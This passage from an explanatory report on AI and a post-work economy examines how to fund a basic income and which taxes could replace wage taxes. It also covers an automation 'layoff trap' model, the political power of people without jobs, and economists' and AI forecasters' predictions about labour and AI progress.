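If output doubles but total pay stays the same, the labour share falls to 30%, and revenue becomes

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 12% = 14.4% of output, or $8.9 trillion.

| | Today | Output doubles, labour share stays at 60% | Output doubles, labour share falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal revenue | $5.2 trillion | $10.4 trillion | $8.9 trillion |
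| Cost as a share of output | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 62% | 31% | 36% |

In the last column, revenue has grown by $3.7 trillion, which would cover the payment without any increase in tax rates. But that works only if the government spends no more on everything else. If its other spending doubled along with the economy, it would need an extra $1.5 trillion before it paid anyone a basic income. (Both sums ignore the existing deficit.)

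The $3.24 trillion overstates the burden on taxpayers as a group, because many would get back what they paid. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no worse off. But few people could live well on $1,000 a month, and paying $4,000 would cost about $13 trillion, which is 42% of today's output or 21% of the output of an economy twice as large.

### What could governments tax instead of wages?

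European governments face the same problem because most of them tax labour more heavily than capital. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model how automation would affect these governments' budgets. In the main scenario for the EU, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, yet the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of output, almost entirely because income shifts from labour to capital.

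That result assumes public services grow by 11.3%, as fast as people want them to. If services grew by only 7.3%, the deficit would not rise, and if governments froze them, it would fall by 1.5 points. But if foreigners owned the additional machines, the deficit would rise even with frozen services, because much of the income would leave the country. The model also leaves out any rise in unemployment, which would increase the deficit.

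Governments could tax profits when income moves from workers to owners, but the companies that build AI models have little or no profit to tax. Even if the government took all of NVIDIA's operating profit at the latest quarterly rate, each US adult would get only about $96 a month. Companies can also report their profits in countries with lower taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that even a levy on AI companies' excess profits causes an economic loss if they respond by supplying less AI.

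A capital gains tax applies to founders and investors whose wealth comes from rising share prices. But they can postpone it by not selling, and US law generally cancels the tax on gains in assets that people hold until they die. Revenue would also collapse with share prices, so a basic income that relied on this tax would be hardest to fund in a crash.

Compute is harder to hide than profit, because data centres are enormous and use a lot of power. A tax on compute would also make human workers more competitive. But it would fall equally on AI that replaces a clerk and AI that looks for a cancer drug, and companies could build new data centres in other countries. A tax on sales of AI would raise little for now. At 10%, it would bring in about $6.8 billion a year from Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of revenue, or $25 per US adult.

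Land can't be moved abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. It could also become much more valuable if machines compete with people for space. In Korinek and Suh's example, land earns 10% of national income. Taxing away that much of today's US output would raise $3.1 trillion, almost enough to fund the $1,000 a month. But officials would have to value land separately from the buildings on it, and a retired homeowner may own valuable land but have little cash to pay the tax.

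A consumption tax has the broadest reach, because people pay it when they spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. US consumers spend about $21 trillion a year, so a 15.4% tax on all of it would fund the $1,000 a month. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would pay about $6,200 in tax and receive $12,000, while someone who spends $200,000 would pay about $31,000.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think a consumption tax could become the main tax once AI displaces labour. But it would miss income that owners reinvest instead of spending. If autonomous AI systems eventually use a growing share of resources, human consumption will be too small a base, and governments may have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting timber, where taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people value income today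 over income later.

Consumption looks like the most dependable of these tax bases for funding a basic income in the near future, and land would be a useful addition. Neither tax requires AI companies to be profitable.

### The layoff trap

Taxes can also affect how many jobs firms automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms replace more workers than is good even for the firms' owners. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, and all the firms in the market share the lost sales.

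Suppose ten identical firms pay each worker $100,000 a year, and AI can do the same job for $30,000, saving $70,000. People who lose their jobs recover 30% of their income from new work or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each automated job then costs the ten firms together

0.5 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $35,000

in lost sales, but the firm that automated it bears only $3,500.

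Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the next job rises steadily from zero for a firm's easiest job to $140,000 for its hardest. Each firm automates until that cost reaches $66,500, which is its saving minus its own lost sales. That happens at 47.5% of its jobs. If the firms took the full $35,000 in lost sales into account, they would stop at 25%. Their profits would then be about $4,400 higher per original job than with no automation, compared with about $800 higher at 47.5%.

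The firms could promise each other to stop at 25%, but each would gain by breaking the promise, whatever the others did.

A basic income doesn't change this. It raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates another job, so the firm still compares a $70,000 saving with a $3,500 loss. A tax on profits doesn't help either, because it reduces the gain and the loss by the same percentage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would instead charge the firm for the harm it does to the other nine firms, which is $31,500 per automated job. Its net gain before the cost of integrating the AI then falls to $35,000, and it stops automating at 25%.

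They still see a role for basic income in protecting living standards. Payments aimed at people who lose their jobs, such as wage insurance, do shrink the problem in the model because they replace some of the lost spending. Retraining, which the automation tax could fund, also helps. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

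The model depends on the lost spending not returning to the firms. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and the money that firms pay for AI doesn't return as sales either. If owners spent half their profits there, it would make little difference, and the firms in the example would still automate about 45% of their jobs. But in the wider economy, payments for AI become income for chip makers, builders and AI companies' staff. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that gains to firms, investors and other workers offset about 86% of the demand lost from exposed workers. Even if AI's excess profits reached 10% of output, the remaining gap would be only about 0.04% of output.

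The model also leaves out central banks, which would normally cut interest rates in response to a general fall in spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and they acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce it. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that a basic income would slow automation, but a weak reason to expect demand to collapse.

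A permanent tax may not be necessary even if the trap is real. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes conditions in which firms would all be content to keep their workers if the others did too. A temporary transfer within the industry could then move them to this better outcome, where they would stay without further help.

An automation tax would also be hard to collect. Firms that adopted Copilot mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing anyone, and a new company that has never employed people has no automated jobs to count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that firms could move the work abroad if only one country had the tax.

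### Would people without jobs keep any power?

A basic income lasts only as long as the government keeps paying it. Today, governments and employers have practical reasons to keep people reasonably content, since they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with AI weakens those reasons and helps people who already have power hold on to it.

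Trammell and Ho describe a historical version of the argument. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because employers needed educated workers, who gathered in cities and could organise strikes. If nobody needs workers, those gains might not last. Force could also become easier to use. Amodei warns that an army of autonomous drones might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse.

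Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't much want, especially the elderly. That is a real counterexample, but pensioners are unusually well protected because they vote in large numbers, most of them paid taxes for decades, and nearly everyone hopes to become one. A 25-year-old who has never had a job would have the vote but not the other two advantages.

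Supporting people without wages might at least become cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts less pressure on governments to redistribute, but says that even a tiny amount of redistribution might let the poor live very well in a very rich world. In an economy ten times the size of today's, paying every US adult $4,000 a month would take only about 4% of output. The low cost would make the payments easier to defend in a democracy, but it wouldn't give people a way to insist on them if democracy failed.

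Supporters of collective ownership therefore want citizens to own part of the capital, so that their income doesn't depend on each year's budget. Trammell and Ho give three more arguments for giving people ownership rather than cash. People might save too little of a basic income to buy shares themselves. Concentrated ownership could give a few people too much political influence, which would harm everyone else. One large fund may also be able to invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

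The main reply is that ownership also depends on the law. A government that can cancel a basic income can also seize shares or spend a fund's returns on other things. Alaska has a wealth fund, and lawmakers have still cut the dividend it pays residents. A national fund that held much of the economy would also give politicians a great deal of power over companies, so it would be a poor safeguard against politicians who stop listening to voters.

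Giving shares directly to citizens avoids some of this, but people could sell them too cheaply, and a small shareholder has little say in a company whose founders control the votes. Kill switches would give people more direct power, at the risk of letting criminals or hostile states shut down essential services.

Bostrom (2025) proposes wide international shareholding in private AI companies, with safeguards against expropriation. Shareholders could include people in countries with no AI companies, whom a US fund would probably leave out. But people with no savings can't buy shares, so someone would have to give them a grant under this proposal too.

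If the worry about power is right, people are in the best position to demand a stake while employers still need their work. But nobody knows yet which companies will end up with the profits. A fund that bought only AI developers in 2023 would have missed NVIDIA, so a fund that owns shares in every large company would be safer.

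## How likely do forecasters think it is?

Most economists who have made numerical forecasts of AI's effects expect more than half of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even if AI improves very quickly. Some people who follow AI research closely expect machines to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Both could be right, because one forecast is about jobs and the other is about what AI can do.

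### What economists expect by 2050

The most detailed forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, so the sample may not represent economists in general.

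Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software developers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

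An ability counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but it counts even if hardly anyone uses AI for it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The 14% is the chance of reaching the rapid scenario's level by 2030, so it excludes the chance of reaching it later.

The economists then forecast the US economy, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives their median answers.

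| | Recent figure | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It would probably fall even if AI had little effect, because the population is ageing. Economists expect 59.2% in the slow scenario, so faster AI progress accounts for 4.2 points of the 7.6-point fall in the rapid scenario. Those 4.2 points represent roughly 10 million people.

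The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than the medians suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' 80% range for 2050 as 45.5% to 61% for participation and 1% to 7% for growth. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' answers, the chance of participation below 45% was about one in seven.

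Even 45% might not amount to a post-work economy, because the participation rate includes retired people. Suppose that in 2050 people aged 65 and over make up 28% of everyone over 16, and that a fifth of them work. If overall participation is 55%, the rate among people aged 16 to 64 is

(0.55 − 0.28 × 0.2) / 0.72 ≈ 69%.

If overall participation is 45%, the rate for this group is still about 55%. It drops below half only when overall participation falls below about 42%. Some people in the labour force would be unemployed, but the median economist expects only 6% unemployment in the rapid scenario.

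Policy could also lower participation. Economists expected a basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% consumption tax, to reduce participation by two percentage points by 2030. About 37% of the economists supported the policy, compared with 48% of the public.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 57% of the variation in forecasts of participation in 2050 to each economist's own uncertainty about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and another 40% to disagreement among economists about this. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounts for only 0.2%. On the median answers, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would therefore cut the participation forecast only from 58.3% to 55%.

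A weakness of this result is that economists who imagined different kinds of AI when they read the rapid scenario would appear to disagree about economics, even if they only disagreed about AI. The survey form also showed historical data prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards past trends.

### Forecasts of much faster change

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In November 2026, the group moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

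Their main evidence is METR's report on Anthropic, which estimates that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup. From this they conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2^0.8). Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Even at half, the factor would be 2^0.5, or about 1.4, which would make 2027 look less likely.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

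Patel's argument starts from mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field. AI is best at well-defined problems with answers it can check. He thinks this strength matters even more in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company mainly needs to know whether a change makes its models better, while mathematicians also want new concepts. This is a good reason to expect faster AI research, but a weaker reason to expect rapid progress in work whose results are hard to check.

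Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He doubts that better software can keep accelerating AI research for long without more compute and data, and gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Even Erdil's date is early compared with the economists' survey, since his median implies even odds of full automation ten years before 2050.

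Some business leaders have made predictions about work itself. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In November 2025 Musk predicted that work would be optional in ten to twenty years. Musk's forecast comes closest to a post-work economy, but he gave no model or probability for it.

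### Have economists changed their minds?

The economists finished the survey before the mathematical breakthroughs and METR's estimate in autumn 2026, so they might now give the rapid scenario more than 14%. Karger and colleagues report that a separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, already gave it a higher probability than that, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

When that panel answered more questions in April and May, its experts raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A rating of 8 means an impact comparable to that of electricity, and 9 to that of agriculture. Most expected artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050.

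Macroeconomists in a newer survey, dated 30 November 2026, gave no sign of expecting an upheaval soon. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), they forecast continued growth, and their most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause of a recession would be a collapse in spending on AI. The results give little indication of what they expect for 2050.

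*'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called in July for urgent work to understand AI's economic effects. Economists can take the risk of a post-work economy seriously without expecting it to happen. The public seems to expect moderate change. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed US adults, the median answers matched a scenario in which employment in cognitive jobs falls by 4% by 2030. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, most cognitive workers still have jobs by then, but nearly one in five is unemployed, which would be a disaster for many families.

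### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from what the forecasters mean by automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counted AI as generally intelligent if it could outperform most professionals at non-physical work for up to five times the cost. An AI that cost $500,000 to do a $100,000 job would qualify, but few employers would buy it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are also about AI's abilities, so they could come true while most office workers still had jobs.

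The economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, likewise expects change to take years and probably decades, with sudden shifts in particular jobs. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment. But AI could spread faster than electricity did, because software needs no new wiring.

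Present models also have limits that test scores may not show. Patel predicts an early date for superintelligence, but he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says these models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. A new employee, by contrast, improves over six months by learning how the firm works.

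Physical work accounts for more of the gap. The rapid scenario includes very capable robots, but economists who departed from it in their written answers mostly assumed slower progress in robotics. That may explain why their forecasts are so mild. Under the scenario as written, firms would have about twenty years to adopt machines that were already as cheap and reliable as people in 2030, yet the economists forecast that growth would reach only 3.5%. This looks too cautious unless regulation, construction or customers' preference for people holds automation back for a very long time. The economists expect care and service jobs to grow from about 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57%.

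Both camps can agree that weak links limit growth but disagree about how long those links will need people. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation relies on past rates of automation, which are a poor guide if AI can also learn the new jobs that people would otherwise move into. The economists' wide range for the rapid scenario is therefore more informative than their median.

### How earlier predictions turned out

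People have predicted full automation too early in the past. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

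The AI Futures Project has checked its own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. At the revised pace, two years of predicted progress would take about two years and eight months.

The group has also been too cautious. In August 2026, it reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its dates had hardly changed. Three months later, it inferred an acceleration from METR's report, and even its most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance to one that large. The group changed its dates a lot because of that one report, so it could easily change them again.

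Amodei has predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than its effect on jobs. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, a year after the deadline, but this doesn't show that the same was true elsewhere.

His warning about jobs runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. The fastest version, in which the damage took only a year, was wrong. US unemployment is still far below 10%. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 4.3% in the year to June 2026, so to halve from its mid-2025 level by mid-2030, it would have to fall by about 15% a year from now on:

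0.957 × 0.85^4 ≈ 0.5.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His view is hard to dispute for total employment, but it could miss effects that appear as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment, as *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected both hiring and firing to stay low for another year, and that it considers the wave of layoffs delayed rather than cancelled. A forecast of delayed layoffs needs a deadline, because without one, steady employment could never show it to be wrong.
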